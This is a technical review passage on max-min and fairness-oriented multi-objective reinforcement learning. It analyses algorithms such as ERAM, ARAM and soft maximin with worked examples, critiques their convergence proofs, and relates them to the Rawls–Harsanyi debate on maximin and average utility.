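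Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, recommend a similar compromise for agents that must respect human values. They argue that people hold several conflicting values with no agreed exchange rate, and that a strict maximin rule could become too inflexible with dozens of objectives. They also suggest that balancing several measures could reduce the pressure on any one of them, which would help with Goodhart's law (a measure tends to become less reliable once it is a target), but they don't test this. In a separate essay, they say they are "moderately convinced" that multi-objective reinforcement learning is worth exploring as a route to safe superintelligence.

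Their method applies a concave function to each objective's value and adds the results. The functions they propose have different implications, which appear when each function is applied to the expected values in the two-action example.

| Function of each value x | Probability of A | Values |
|---|---|---|
| ELA: 1 − exp(−x) | 0.477 | (1.91, 0.52) |
| SFELLA: log(x + 1) if x > 0, otherwise 1 − exp(−x) | 0.875 | (3.5, 0.125) |
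| LELA: 1 + x − exp(−x) | 1 | (4, 0) |

Exponential loss aversion (ELA) ranks policies exactly as the soft minimum does at τ_w = 1. LELA adds a linear term, which in this example is enough to leave the second objective with zero return.

SFELLA, the function that performed best in their tests, treats zero as the boundary between gains and losses. It penalises losses exponentially, but above zero it is logarithmic and protects the worst objective much less. Subtracting 5 from both values makes them negative and moves SFELLA's solution from p = 0.875 to p = 0.477, but would not change the soft minimum's solution. They chose this dependence on zero so that the agent would compare each action with doing nothing. It makes sense where zero means "no harm", but it would be arbitrary for a score with no natural zero.

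The experiments used small grid worlds to compare SFELLA with a method that requires the agent to reach a safety threshold before it pursues its main goal. SFELLA learned faster on three of the four tasks. This result is encouraging for learning speed but is little evidence of whether SFELLA's compromises match human values.

### A reference vector that follows the policy

In Byeon and colleagues' ERAM method, the entropy term pulls the weights towards equality. Their ARAM variant pulls them towards a reference vector c instead, so the penalty becomes τ_w KL(w‖c) and the best reply becomes w_k ∝ c_k exp(−V_k/τ_w).

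If c never changed, the learner would maximise −τ_w log Σ_k c_k exp(−V_k/τ_w), a soft minimum in which some objectives count more than others. In ARAM, however, c comes from the current policy's own data. If j is the objective with the lowest value, then

c = softmax( E[r_1r_j], …, E[r_Kr_j] ),

where the expectation is over the states and actions that the policy visits. The aim is to emphasise the worst objective and those whose rewards move with it, so that the agent can improve several struggling objectives together.

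In the two-action example, the rewards of A and B never overlap. When the second objective is worst, the reference vector c = softmax(0, 1 − p) favours that objective. At τ_w = 1, the learner and the weight player are in equilibrium at p ≈ 0.35, with values of about (1.39, 0.65). ERAM's solution for the same τ_w is (1.91, 0.52), so the reference vector brings the agent closer to max-min here.

The result depends on the sign of the rewards. Byeon and colleagues call E[r_kr_j] a correlation, but they don't subtract the means or divide by the standard deviations. If the rewards are always (−3, −1), the products with the worst objective are 9 and 3, and c puts nearly all its weight on the worst objective, as intended. If they are always (1, 3), the products are 1 and 3, and c puts 88% of its weight on the better-performing objective. The formula therefore works better for waiting times, which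 enter as negative rewards, than for positive scores. Large rewards also push c towards a single objective, because this softmax has no temperature to offset their scale.

ARAM doesn't maximise any fixed function of the value vector, because c depends on the policy. A coin toss between rewards of (3, 0) and (0, 3) has the same value vector as a guaranteed reward of (1.5, 1.5). If ties for the worst objective go to the first one, c is (0.99, 0.01) for the coin toss and (0.5, 0.5) for the guaranteed reward, so the two policies get different weights.

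The learner also treats the current weights as given and ignores its own effect on c. In the two-action example, an agent that accounted for this effect would choose p ≈ 0.41 instead of 0.35. The equilibrium therefore doesn't maximise even the policy-dependent version of the soft minimum, and the proof of Pareto optimality no longer applies. Byeon and colleagues leave the theory of ARAM to future work, so for now the evidence for it is experimental.

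## Algorithms and what their convergence proofs cover

The regularised game has an equilibrium, but learning may not reach it. The adversary changes the weights each time the agent changes its policy, and both can keep changing without settling. Last-iterate convergence means that the current policy and weights settle. Average-iterate convergence is weaker because it only requires their averages over training to settle, so the final policy may still be bad.

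### Training on the worst objective

The most direct method is to train on whichever objective currently has the lowest value. Suppose the agent in the two-action example does this, each time training until it has the best policy for that objective. If the second objective is lowest, the agent learns to always choose B, with values (0, 1). The first objective is now lowest, so the agent retrains and learns to always choose A, with values (4, 0). It alternates between these two policies forever, and both have a minimum of 0. Averaging them gives p = 1/2 and a minimum of 0.5, still below the max-min policy's 0.8.

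Smaller policy changes reduce the problem. With a single state, the natural policy gradient method multiplies each action's probability by exp(η × the action's reward), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. With η = 1, a step on the first objective multiplies the odds of A by e⁴, and a step on the second divides them by e. Starting from p = 0.5, the agent ends up cycling through five policies.

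| Probability of A | V_1 | V_2 | Objective for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.881 | 3.52 | 0.12 | Second |
| 0.731 | 2.92 | 0.27 | Second |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | Second |
| 0.269 | 1.08 | 0.73 | Second |
| 0.119 | 0.48 | 0.88 | First |

The first objective gets all the weight in one step out of five, so the weights average (0.2, 0.8), as in the max-min game. But the policies average p = 0.5, far from 0.2. With η = 0.1, p cycles over a narrower range, from 0.198 to 0.269, and averages 0.232. The weights still jump between (1, 0) and (0, 1) however small η is. GGF-PPO switches weights this way, and Byeon and colleagues note that such switching guarantees only average-iterate convergence.

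Moving the weights gradually doesn't solve the problem by itself. Suppose the adversary uses multiplicative weights with step size λ, so that it multiplies each weight by exp(−λV_k) and rescales. Let e = (0.2, 0.8), which is the equilibrium choice of both players in this example, and measure the distance from equilibrium by

D = λ KL(e‖π) + η KL(e‖w).

If we describe each player's choice by its log-odds, the joint step is always at right angles to the gradient of D. D is convex in the log-odds, so such a step can only increase it. The players therefore circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. At η = λ = 1, their distance from equilibrium grows by about 28% per step when the players are close to it. Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2022), in *Regularized Gradient Descent Ascent for Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games*, recall that plain gradient steps can similarly diverge or cycle, even in games with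 one state.

The cause is the interaction between the players, not the policy update. Li and Wei (2026), in *On the Policy Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent Methods*, prove that when the reward is fixed, natural policy gradient converges to a single optimal policy at any constant step size, even without entropy regularisation and when many policies are optimal. That policy may not be the max-min one. For example, with the weights held at (0.2, 0.8), the agent keeps its initial p.

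### Estimating the gradient with perturbed copies

An alternative is to focus on the adversary's problem of minimising the convex function L_τ(w), the best regularised return the agent can get against w. Park and colleagues designed their 2024 algorithm to do this without a model of the rewards or transition probabilities. According to Byeon and colleagues, earlier methods either approximated the max-min objective or needed a model of the environment.

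The agent learns by soft Q-learning, which uses observed transitions to estimate the action scores in the soft Bellman equation. A neural network, the Q-network, stores these estimates. Each round of the algorithm then has five steps:

1. The agent acts using its current Q-network and stores the transitions it observes.
2. It makes N copies of the network and gives each copy a slightly different weight vector w + μu, where u is random Gaussian noise and μ sets the size of the change.
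3. It trains each copy for one gradient step on the stored transitions, using that copy's weights, and computes an estimate of L_τ from the result.
4. It fits a linear regression of these estimates on the weights, takes the slopes as an estimate of the gradient of L_τ, and discards the copies.
5. It moves w a short distance against the gradient, projects the result back onto the set of valid weights, and trains the main network with the new weights.

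The projection finds the nearest vector of non-negative weights that sum to one. In the two-action example with τ = 0.5 and equal weights, the softmax policy has p = 0.953, and the gradient is its value vector, (3.81, 0.05). A step of size 0.1 turns (0.5, 0.5) into (0.119, 0.495), which sums to 0.614, so the projection adds 0.193 to each entry, giving weights of about (0.31, 0.69).

Park and colleagues prove that as N grows, the regression slopes approach the gradient of a smoothed version of L_τ, which averages L_τ over random perturbations of the weights. The smoothed function differs from L_τ by at most a constant times μ√K. In their traffic-light task, the gap between the roads narrowed as N increased, and they conclude that the method needs about 20 copies. The proof assumes the agent knows L_τ exactly at every perturbed weight vector. The practical algorithm takes only one gradient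 step, which captures only part of how the optimal scores would change, so the theorem does not fully justify it.

In the two-action example, even exact gradient steps on the weights converge to the minimum only if the step size is below τ, because the curve bends more sharply as τ falls. Byeon and colleagues say that the earlier method guarantees only average-iterate convergence. They compared it with their own algorithm, ERAM, on three randomly generated problems, each with two states, two actions and two objectives. The earlier method oscillated, while ERAM approached the optimal value, apart from a gap due to regularisation.

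### ERAM's two updates

ERAM doesn't need the copies. The gradient of the payoff with respect to the weights is the policy's value vector, so the agent can estimate all K values with one network and pass them to the adversary. Both players then update once per round, and neither has to finish learning before the other updates.

Each update follows the principle of mirror descent. A player improves a linear approximation of its payoff while paying a KL penalty for moving away from its current choice. For the weights, Byeon and colleagues leave the entropy term exact and choose w to maximise

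−λ Σ_k w_kV_k + λτ_w H(w) − KL(w‖w_t),

where w_t is the current weight vector, V is the current policy's value vector and λ is the step size. Collecting terms gives Σ_k w_k(log w_{t,k} − λV_k) + (1 + λτ_w)H(w). This has the same form as the problem that led to the softmax policy, so the solution is

w_{t+1,k} ∝ w_{t,k}^β exp(−(1 − β)V_k/τ_w), with β = 1/(1 + λτ_w).

The new weights interpolate between the current weights and the adversary's best reply, softmax(−V/τ_w). They would equal the best reply at β = 0 and the current weights at β = 1. Here β = 1/(1 + λτ_w), which always lies between 0 and 1. Standard mirror descent, which also approximates the entropy term, gives the same formula with β = 1 − λτ_w, which is negative when λτ_w is above 1.

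The agent uses the natural policy gradient, which adjusts the ordinary gradient for how much each parameter affects the action probabilities. If the policy has a separate softmax parameter for every state-action pair, the update is

π_{t+1}(a|s) ∝ π_t(a|s)^α exp((1 − α)Q_t(s, a)/τ), with α = 1 − ητ/(1 − γ).

Q_t(s, a) is the expected regularised return from taking action a in state s and then following the current policy, with rewards weighted by w_t. The two updates have the same form, with α and τ in one taking the place of β and τ_w in the other.

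For neural networks, Byeon and colleagues replace the natural policy gradient with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that discourages large changes in action probabilities. A value network with K outputs estimates V. PPO uses each action's advantage, which measures how much better the action is than the policy's average. ERAM computes one advantage per objective and combines them using the current weights, which are still calculated with the same formula.

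### A worked run

In the two-action example γ = 0, so Q is just the weighted reward. With η = λ = 1 and τ = τ_w = 0.5, α = 1/2 and β = 2/3. Let z be the log-odds of A and u the log-odds of the first weight. The updates become

z_{t+1} = z_t/2 + 5w_1 − 1,

u_{t+1} = (2/3)(u_t − (5p − 1)).

The algorithm starts at p = w_1 = 0.5 and z = u = 0. The first step gives z = 1.5 and u = −1, so the probability of A rises to 0.818 and the first weight falls to 0.269. The agent moves towards A because A has the larger average reward, while the adversary shifts weight to the second objective in the same step.

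| Step | Probability of A | w_1 | V_1 | V_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.818 | 0.269 | 3.27 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.749 | 0.061 | 3.00 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.464 | 0.025 | 1.86 | 0.54 |
| 4 | 0.280 | 0.035 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
| 5 | 0.215 | 0.078 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 6 | 0.221 | 0.155 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| 7 | 0.298 | 0.231 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 0.432 | 0.244 | 1.73 | 0.57 |
| Limit | 0.374 | 0.149 | 1.50 | 0.63 |

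The players still overshoot, but the entropy terms pull them towards the equilibrium. Near the limit, their distance from it shrinks by about 9% per step, so the swings halve roughly every seven steps. The policy at step 5 has a higher minimum than the policy in the limit because it passes close to the max-min solution at p = 0.2. With τ_w = 0.5, the equilibrium is worse than the max-min solution on the second objective, but better on the first by a larger amount.

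Slowing the adversary makes the pair converge faster. If λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the equilibrium stays the same, but when the pair is near it, their distance from it shrinks by about 26% per step. The agent then has time to respond to one set of weights before the adversary moves far to another.

### The last-iterate theorem

Byeon and colleagues prove that ERAM converges if the problem has finitely many states and actions, the policy has a softmax parameter for every state-action pair, and the agent can evaluate its policy exactly. They express both step sizes through one small number ε:

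η = ε(1 − γ)/τ, λ = ε²/(τ_w(1 − ε²)).

With these choices α = 1 − ε and β = 1 − ε², so the weights change on a slower scale than the policy. The theorem allows any ε below about 0.4(1 − γ). It also requires

τ_w ≥ 12K(r_max + τ log|A|)²/(τ(1 − γ)⁴),

where r_max is the largest absolute reward. Under these conditions, the errors in the log-probabilities of the policy, in the weights and in Q all shrink at least as fast as a constant times (1 − ε²/2)^t, whatever the starting point.

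To bring the errors below ε_acc, ERAM therefore needs on the order of (1/ε²) log(1/ε_acc) iterations. With ε = 0.01, each further decimal place of accuracy takes at most about 46,000 iterations. The constants in the bound depend on a norm left unspecified in the proof, so they may also depend on ε.

The guarantee also extends to inexact evaluation. If every estimated value is within δ of the truth, the errors shrink until they reach a floor proportional to δ/ε². Lowering this floor to ε_acc requires δ to be proportional to ε²ε_acc. For the sample bound, Byeon and colleagues assume a simulator that can draw a next state for any state-action pair on request, and fresh samples in every round. Ignoring logarithmic factors, the total per state-action pair is then on the order of

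K/((1 − γ)³ε⁶ε_acc²).

The bound grows very quickly as γ approaches 1, because ε must shrink with 1 − γ. For two objectives and γ = 0.95, the factors other than ε_acc come to about 10¹⁵ even at the largest ε the theorem allows with inexact evaluation. The bound shows that a finite number of samples is enough, but it can't be used to estimate how many a designer would need in practice.

### Testing the condition on τ_w

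Byeon and colleagues announce "global last-iterate convergence" in their abstract without mentioning the condition on τ_w. The condition turns out to be very restrictive. Their smallest test problems have K = 2 objectives, |A| = 2 actions, rewards between 1 and 20, γ = 0.95 and τ = 0.05. Putting these into the formula gives

τ_w ≥ 12 × 2 × (20 + 0.035)²/(0.05 × 0.05⁴) ≈ 3.1 × 10¹⁰.

The experiments use τ_w = 0.05, which is about 600 billion times smaller.

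At the required level, the adversary has almost no effect. The values in this setting lie between 20 and 400, so two objectives can differ by at most 380. At equilibrium, the log of the ratio between two weights is the difference in the objectives' values divided by τ_w, which is at most about 10⁻⁸ here. Each weight is therefore within a few billionths of 1/2. The resulting policy's action probabilities differ by at most about 0.02% from those of an agent that maximises the equal-weight average with the same policy entropy.

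Other settings don't avoid the problem. The values of two objectives can never differ by more than 2r_max/(1 − γ). Dividing this by the smallest τ_w that the theorem allows, and using (x + y)² ≥ 4xy on the squared term, gives

|log(w_i/w_j)| ≤ (1 − γ)³/(24K log|A|)

for any two equilibrium weights. With two objectives, two actions and no future, the right side is 0.03, so one weight can be at most about 3% larger than the other. More objectives, more actions or a higher discount factor bring the weights even closer together. Changing τ or rescaling the rewards doesn't help, because neither appears in the bound. The theorem therefore applies only to games in which the adversary barely favours the worst objective.

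In the two-action example with τ = 0.5, the condition requires τ_w to be at least 907. The equilibrium then has p = 0.952 and values of (3.81, 0.05), which is nearly the same policy as the equal-weight average gives (p = 0.953).

The theorem therefore does not cover the small coefficients that keep the regularised solution close to the max-min one. The value lost to regularisation is at most τ_w log K + τ log|A|/(1 − γ). In the test problems, this bound is about 2 × 10¹⁰ for the τ_w that the theorem requires, although no value exceeds 400. For the τ_w used in the experiments, the bound is 0.73.

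### Why ERAM can converge anyway

The condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary, and the proof shows where it is too strict. Byeon and colleagues track the sizes of the policy error and the weight error, along with a third quantity that helps to control Q. A policy error changes the values, which causes a weight error. The weight error then changes the weighted reward, which causes a new policy error. The proof takes τ_w large enough to make this feedback weak.

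A proof that uses only the sizes of the interaction terms ignores the direction of the feedback. In the max-min game, the adversary's response pushes the agent back towards equilibrium. In the worked run, this correction causes overshooting, but the players still converge. If we replace the interaction terms near the equilibrium with their absolute values, as such a proof does, the predicted error grows by 29% per step instead of shrinking by 9%, so the proof technique would fail to show that this run converges.

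The two-action example converges without weight entropy. With τ = 0.5, η = λ = 1 and τ_w = 0, the policy entropy alone stops the outward drift. Near the equilibrium, the errors shrink by about 15% per step, and the policy converges to p = 0.2, the exact max-min solution. This shows that a large τ_w is not always needed, though one small example can't establish a general rule.

The experiments on small random problems are also encouraging. Byeon and colleagues generated 50 problems in each of three sizes, with two to four states, two to four actions, and two, four or six objectives. All the runs used τ = τ_w = 0.05, η = 0.01 and λ = 0.0001. They measured progress by the Nash gap, the total amount that the two players could gain by each changing strategy alone in the game without entropy:

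Nash gap = max_{π′} Σ_k w_kV_k(π′) − min_k V_k(π).

The max-min value always lies between the second term and the first, so the policy's minimum is below the best possible by at most the gap between them. In the limit of the worked run, the gap is 0.851 − 0.626 = 0.225, while the actual shortfall is 0.8 − 0.626 = 0.174.

In the experiments, the average gap fell quickly for all three sizes, and the plotted values and weights settled. The ARAM variant, which has no convergence theorem, behaved similarly on problems with ten objectives. The policy step size corresponds to ε = 0.01, which is below the theorem's limit of about 0.02, and the weight step is slower than the theorem's formula gives. These runs are good evidence that ERAM can converge in the range of τ_w that a designer would want. They don't show what happens with many states, where a policy takes longer to adjust.

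With neural networks, ERAM departs further from the theorem's assumptions. PPO does not compute the exact policy update, no one can bound the value network's errors in advance, and the policy entropy coefficient τ in the traffic-light experiments is only 10⁻⁶. Because τ is in the denominator of the condition, this coefficient alone makes the condition 50,000 times stricter than at τ = 0.05. The step sizes that Byeon and colleagues chose for ERAM in those experiments imply a τ_w between about 2.5 and 16. At τ_w = 2.5, if the values of two roads differ by 25, one equilibrium weight is more than 20,000 times the other. The reported returns are in the thousands, so if the value network uses the same scale, the adversary is close to picking only the worst road.

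### Guarantees for regularised Markov games

Research on two-player zero-sum Markov games, also called Shapley's stochastic games, provides stronger evidence that entropy can produce last-iterate convergence near the max-min solution. Byeon and colleagues describe the max-min problem as a special case of these games in which the second player must use the same weights in every state and cannot influence the transitions.

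Zeng and colleagues analyse gradient descent ascent, in which the players take turns making ordinary gradient steps. They observe that the method usually oscillates without entropy. If both players have an entropy bonus with the same coefficient, the regularised game has a unique equilibrium, and the method converges to it at a geometric rate. The proof uses a property of the regularised game. If none of a player's action probabilities is close to zero, its gradient can be small only when the player is close to its best reply. The analysis also assumes that every state has a positive chance of being the starting state.

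Zeng and colleagues then lower the coefficient towards zero during training, so that the players approach an equilibrium of the original game. The error of the last iterate after k steps is on the order of k^(−1/3), so reducing it tenfold takes about a thousand times as many steps. This is much slower than the geometric rate for a constant coefficient, but the regularisation leaves no permanent bias. Zeng and colleagues say the best earlier analysis of the method without entropy covers only the average of the iterates and implies a rate worse than k^(−1/10.5).

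These theorems don't apply directly to ERAM because the second player in Zeng and colleagues' game can choose a different distribution in each state. An adversary with that freedom would change the max-min objective. A designer could still borrow the idea of lowering τ and τ_w gradually, but the schedule would need its own proof.

A 2022 result by Shicong Cen, Yuejie Chi, Simon Du and Lin Xiao on "optimistic" multiplicative weights is a closer match. In this method, each player anticipates the other's next move before updating. Byeon and colleagues report that they checked the proof and found that it also works for the max-min problem if the players have equal step sizes and matching entropy terms. The terms match when τ_w = τ/(1 − γ), because only the policy's entropy accumulates over time.

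In the small test problems, this gives τ_w = 1 instead of 3.1 × 10¹⁰. The entropy terms can then lower the minimum by at most about 1.4, while values range from 20 to 400. If the adapted proof is right, an agent can therefore have a last-iterate guarantee for a game close to the max-min problem. However, Byeon and colleagues only outline the adaptation. The adapted proof also covers the optimistic method rather than ERAM, whose players use different step sizes and don't anticipate each other's moves.

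## Worst-case and average-case aggregation compared

Maximising the minimum is one of several rules for combining objectives. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and Siddique and colleagues judge these rules by three properties. Efficiency means a value vector scores higher than any vector it dominates. Impartiality means swapping the values of two objectives leaves the score unchanged. Equity, or the Pigou–Dalton principle, means the score rises when value moves from a better-off objective to a worse-off one, provided the amount is smaller than the gap between them.

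The average lacks equity because moving value from a better-off objective to a worse-off one doesn't change the total. The minimum also lacks equity, since (1, 5, 9) and (1, 6, 8) tie even though the second is more equal. It lacks efficiency too, because (1, 1) and (1, 3) tie even though the second is better on one objective and worse on none. Two intermediate rules, proportional fairness and generalised Gini welfare, are efficient, equitable and impartial between objectives when the values are positive.

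### Four rules on the two-action example

Proportional fairness maximises the sum of the logarithms of the values. In the two-action example this is log(4p) + log(1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/2, with values (2, 0.5). If V* is the value vector of the proportionally fair policy, then every other achievable vector V satisfies

Σ_k (V_k − V_k*)/V_k* ≤ 0.

The left side is the rate at which the sum of logarithms changes as the agent starts to mix in the other policy, so it can't be positive at the optimum. This means no change of policy from the optimum brings percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. For example, moving from (2, 0.5) to (0.8, 0.8) lowers the first value by 60% and raises the second by 60%.

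Under proportional fairness, changing an objective's units only adds a constant to its logarithm, so p stays at 1/2. The choice of zero point still matters, and the rule can't handle negative values such as those for waiting times. Byeon and colleagues point out that proportional fairness is fairly easy to optimise. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the ordinary policy gradients, with weights 1/V_k that change as the agent learns. At p = 1/2 these weights are in the ratio 1 to 4, the same as the adversary's weights in the max-min game, although the policy is different.

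Generalised Gini welfare sorts the values from lowest to highest and adds them up with decreasing weights:

ω_1V_(1) + … + ω_KV_(K), with ω_1 > … > ω_K > 0.

Here V_(1) is the lowest value and the weights sum to one. *LEMUR* (2026), a paper on learning from several people's preferences, halves the weight at each step, which gives 2/3 and 1/3 for two objectives. With these weights, the best policy in the two-action example always chooses A, as it does under the average. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give p = 1/5, as max-min does. The solution jumps from p = 1 to p = 1/5 as ω_1 rises past 0.8, where every p between 1/5 and 1 is equally good. Equity doesn't rule out (4, 0) because it covers only one-for-one transfers, and here each unit gained by the second objective takes four units from the first.

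The jump comes from the limits on the adversary. Siddique and colleagues write the generalised Gini score as the lowest weighted sum over all orderings of the weights ω, so the adversary can reorder the weights but can't put all the weight on one objective. With 2/3 and 1/3, the first objective's weight is always at least 1/3, and A is the better action whenever that weight is above 0.2. With 0.9 and 0.1, the range of that weight includes 0.2, so the adversary can play as it would in the full max-min game.

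*FairDICE* (2025) learns from previously collected data using α-fairness, a smoother family of objectives. α-fairness maximises Σ_k V_k^(1−α)/(1 − α), or the sum of logarithms when α = 1. The objective approaches the plain sum as α falls to zero and max-min as α grows. In the example, the best policy under α-fairness has the ratio V_1/V_2 = 4^(1/α), whereas the soft minimum sets the difference V_1 − V_2 to τ_w log 4.

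| Rule | Probability of A | Values | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal-weight average | 1 | (4, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 2/3 and 1/3 | 1 | (4, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| Proportional fairness (α = 1) | 0.5 | (2, 0.5) | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| α-fairness, α = 2 | 0.333 | (1.33, 0.67) | 1 | 0.67 |
| Generalised Gini, weights 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Max-min | 0.2 | (0.8, 0.8) | 0.8 | 0.8 |

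### The price of max-min

Switching from the average to max-min raises the minimum from 0 to 0.8 but lowers the mean from 2 to 0.8, a 60% drop. The drop can be much larger. If A yields (a, 0) instead of (4, 0), the max-min policy gives both objectives a/(1 + a), which stays below 1 however large a is. With a = 100, the mean falls from 50 to 0.99.

The function L(w), the best weighted value the agent can earn against weights w, shows when max-min costs nothing. At equal weights L is the highest attainable mean, and its minimum over all weights is the max-min value. If the max-min policy gives every objective the same value, the price is therefore

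L(1/K, …, 1/K) − min_w L(w).

In the example, this difference is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2. It is zero if equal weights are among the adversary's best choices. This condition holds in White's problem and at a junction where traffic and layout are the same for every road, so in both cases the max-min policy also has the highest possible mean.

How much max-min reduces the mean also depends on the objectives' units. If each objective runs from 0 to 1, the values in the two-action example are (p, 1 − p), so every policy has a mean of 0.5 and max-min doesn't reduce it. With K objectives on this scale, picking an objective at random and following its best policy gives every objective an expected value of at least 1/K. The max-min policy's minimum is therefore at least 1/K, and so is its mean. Since no policy has a mean above 1, max-min keeps at least 1/K of the best mean. This bound is crude, but it rules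 out the extreme losses that occur when one objective has much larger values than another.

In some problems the mean is irrelevant. Byeon and colleagues give the example of a cloud computing job whose subtasks run on different machines. The job finishes when the slowest subtask does, so speeding up the others doesn't help. This is a good argument for taking a minimum, but it supports the outcome version better than the max-min objective, because each job's finish time depends on whichever subtask is slowest in that run.

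### What fixed weights do well

Besides allowing ordinary algorithms and deterministic policies, fixed weights make one kind of uncertainty easy to handle. Suppose the designer doesn't know the right weights but can assign probabilities to them. If the agent must commit to a policy before anyone finds out, its expected score is

E[Σ_k w_kV_k] = Σ_k E[w_k]V_k,

so the designer can simply train on the mean weights. If (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally likely in the two-action example, the mean weights are equal and the agent always chooses A, for an expected score of 2. The max-min policy scores 0.8 in both cases. A designer who trusts the probabilities and cares only about the expected score has no reason to give up 1.2 for that guarantee.

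The agent can do better still if it knows the weights before it acts. It then chooses A for the weights (1, 0) and B for (0, 1), and scores (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 on average. Because L is convex, knowing the weights in advance never lowers the expected score.

### Learning a policy for every preference

Some methods prepare for this by learning a policy for every weight vector and leaving the choice to the user. They aim to find a convex coverage set, which contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum. In the two-action example, A and B are enough. In larger problems, a single neural network can represent the set by taking the weights as an extra input.

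Covering all weights needs surprisingly little extra data. Wang (2026), in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Under Generative Models*, studies a learner that knows K reward functions with values between 0 and 1, but has to learn the transitions from a simulator. With S states, A actions and H = 1/(1 − γ), finding a policy within ε of optimal for one fixed reward takes on the order of SAH³/ε² samples. Doing so for every weight vector at once multiplies this by

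min{S, 1 + log K},

apart from logarithmic factors in S, A, H and 1/ε. With 100 objectives and many states, the multiplier is about 5.6, while earlier bounds grew in proportion to K. The saving arises because similar weights have similar optimal values, so the same data serve both. Wang also proves a matching lower bound, which holds even if the learner chooses its samples adaptively and returns randomised policies.

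These guarantees concern weighted sums. A set of deterministic policies that contains an optimal policy for every weighted sum can still do poorly on max-min. In the two-action example, A and B cover all weights, but both have a minimum of 0. The set can also leave out a good deterministic compromise. Wang describes a one-state problem with rewards (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.6), in which the third action is best at equal weights and so belongs in the set. If we lower its rewards to (0.4, 0.4), it is not the best action for any weights, since one of the other two always scores at least 0.5. A user who picks one of the remaining two actions gets a minimum of 0, although the third action would give 0.4 and a coin toss between the other two would give 0.5 in expectation.

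Siddique and colleagues extend these methods to fairness by learning a generalised Gini policy for every set of decreasing weights. They state that the convex coverage set always contains an optimal generalised Gini policy, which is true only if the set includes randomised policies that tie for best at some weights. With Gini weights of 0.9 and 0.1 in the two-action example, A scores 0.4, B scores 0.1 and the mixture with p = 1/5 scores 0.8. Siddique and colleagues also show that randomised policies can be fairer than deterministic ones, so one of their three algorithms learns randomised policies.

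A designer can also recover the max-min policy from a coverage set by running Freund and Schapire's method and looking up the agent's policy in the set each round instead of training a new one. If each policy is within ε of optimal for its weights and the designer can evaluate it accurately, averaging the policies' occupancy measures gives a policy within ε + δ_T of the max-min value.

Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii (2026), in *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets*, avoid the missing mixtures by changing what the user's preferences mean. As the first weight in a weighted sum rises past 0.2 in the two-action example, the best policy jumps from B to A. They use smooth Tchebycheff scalarisation instead, with the factors λ_k on the shortfalls as the user's preferences. They prove that every preference vector then has exactly one optimal value vector, which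 is Pareto optimal and changes continuously with the preferences as long as none gets too close to zero. With ideal values (4, 1) and very little smoothing, the two-action example gives

p = 4λ_1/(4λ_1 + λ_2),

which passes through every mixture. In tests on eight benchmark tasks, the policies of Kubo and colleagues generally covered the range of trade-offs better than those from weighted sums.

The user still has to know which preferences to specify. Equal preferences give p = 4/5, while the max-min policy requires λ = (1/17, 16/17), which few people would guess. These methods work best when the user can see the value vectors and choose among them. They don't determine which compromise is right when several people with different interests depend on the same policy.

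### Rawls and Harsanyi

Political philosophers have debated that question. John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) argues for the "difference principle", which judges a society's institutions by how well they serve its worst-off members. Harsanyi's *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?* (1975) defends average utility instead.

Rawls and Harsanyi start from similar thought experiments, in which people choose the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own wealth, talents or position. Since they can't favour themselves, whatever they would rationally choose is fair. Rawls calls this the original position. Harsanyi used his version in the 1950s, before Rawls published his.

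Harsanyi and Rawls disagree about what people behind the veil of ignorance may assume. Harsanyi has them assume an equal chance of being anyone and maximise expected utility, which with n people is the average of the n utilities. Rawls holds that they have no basis for assigning probabilities and should plan for the worst position. If the two objectives in our example were two people, Harsanyi's reasoning would lead to always choosing A, and Rawls's to choosing p = 1/5.

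Harsanyi's best-known objection is to maximin as a rule for individual decisions. In his example, a New Yorker can take a dull, badly paid job at home or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The worst outcome of the Chicago job is death in a plane crash, so maximin recommends the dull job however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi considers it irrational for a choice to depend entirely on a remote possibility. He grants that maximin sometimes gives sensible advice, but only where expected utility gives much the same.

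This objection doesn't apply to the max-min objective in reinforcement learning, which averages over chance before taking the minimum. With a single objective, it is the expected return, so the agent would take the Chicago job if a crash were unlikely enough. Rawls also writes in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (1974) that maximin as a standard of equity and maximin as a rule for uncertain choices are "two very different things", and that his reasons for the first don't depend on the second.

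Harsanyi's examples about distribution are a more serious objection. Two patients have pneumonia, and there is only enough antibiotic for one. One patient is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. According to Harsanyi, the difference principle gives the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off, although it would do far more good for the healthier patient. He makes the same point about a choice between teaching advanced mathematics to a gifted person and giving a severely disabled person training that would help only slightly.

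The antibiotic case is a more extreme version of the two-action example. Suppose the drug would give the first patient 40 more years and the second, who has cancer, half a year. If the first patient receives it with probability p, the expected gains are 40p and (1 − p)/2. The max-min policy sets p = 1/81, so the second patient gets the drug almost 99% of the time and each patient's expected gain is about half a year. Always treating the first patient would give a mean gain of 20 years across the two patients. Proportional fairness would give each patient the drug with probability 1/2.

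Rawls accepts this kind of priority for the worst-off and supports it with Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and not merely as means. He thinks we treat a person as a means if we give up their interests because others would gain more. Harsanyi replies that denying someone a resource they had no prior claim to is not using them. Even if it were, he argues, denying the first patient a cure to give the second a few more months would be a worse case of the same wrong. A defender of Rawls can answer that this priority is meant for choosing a society's basic institutions, whereas these examples concern single allocations. That answer would also limit how far one can appeal to Rawls for a traffic controller's decisions.

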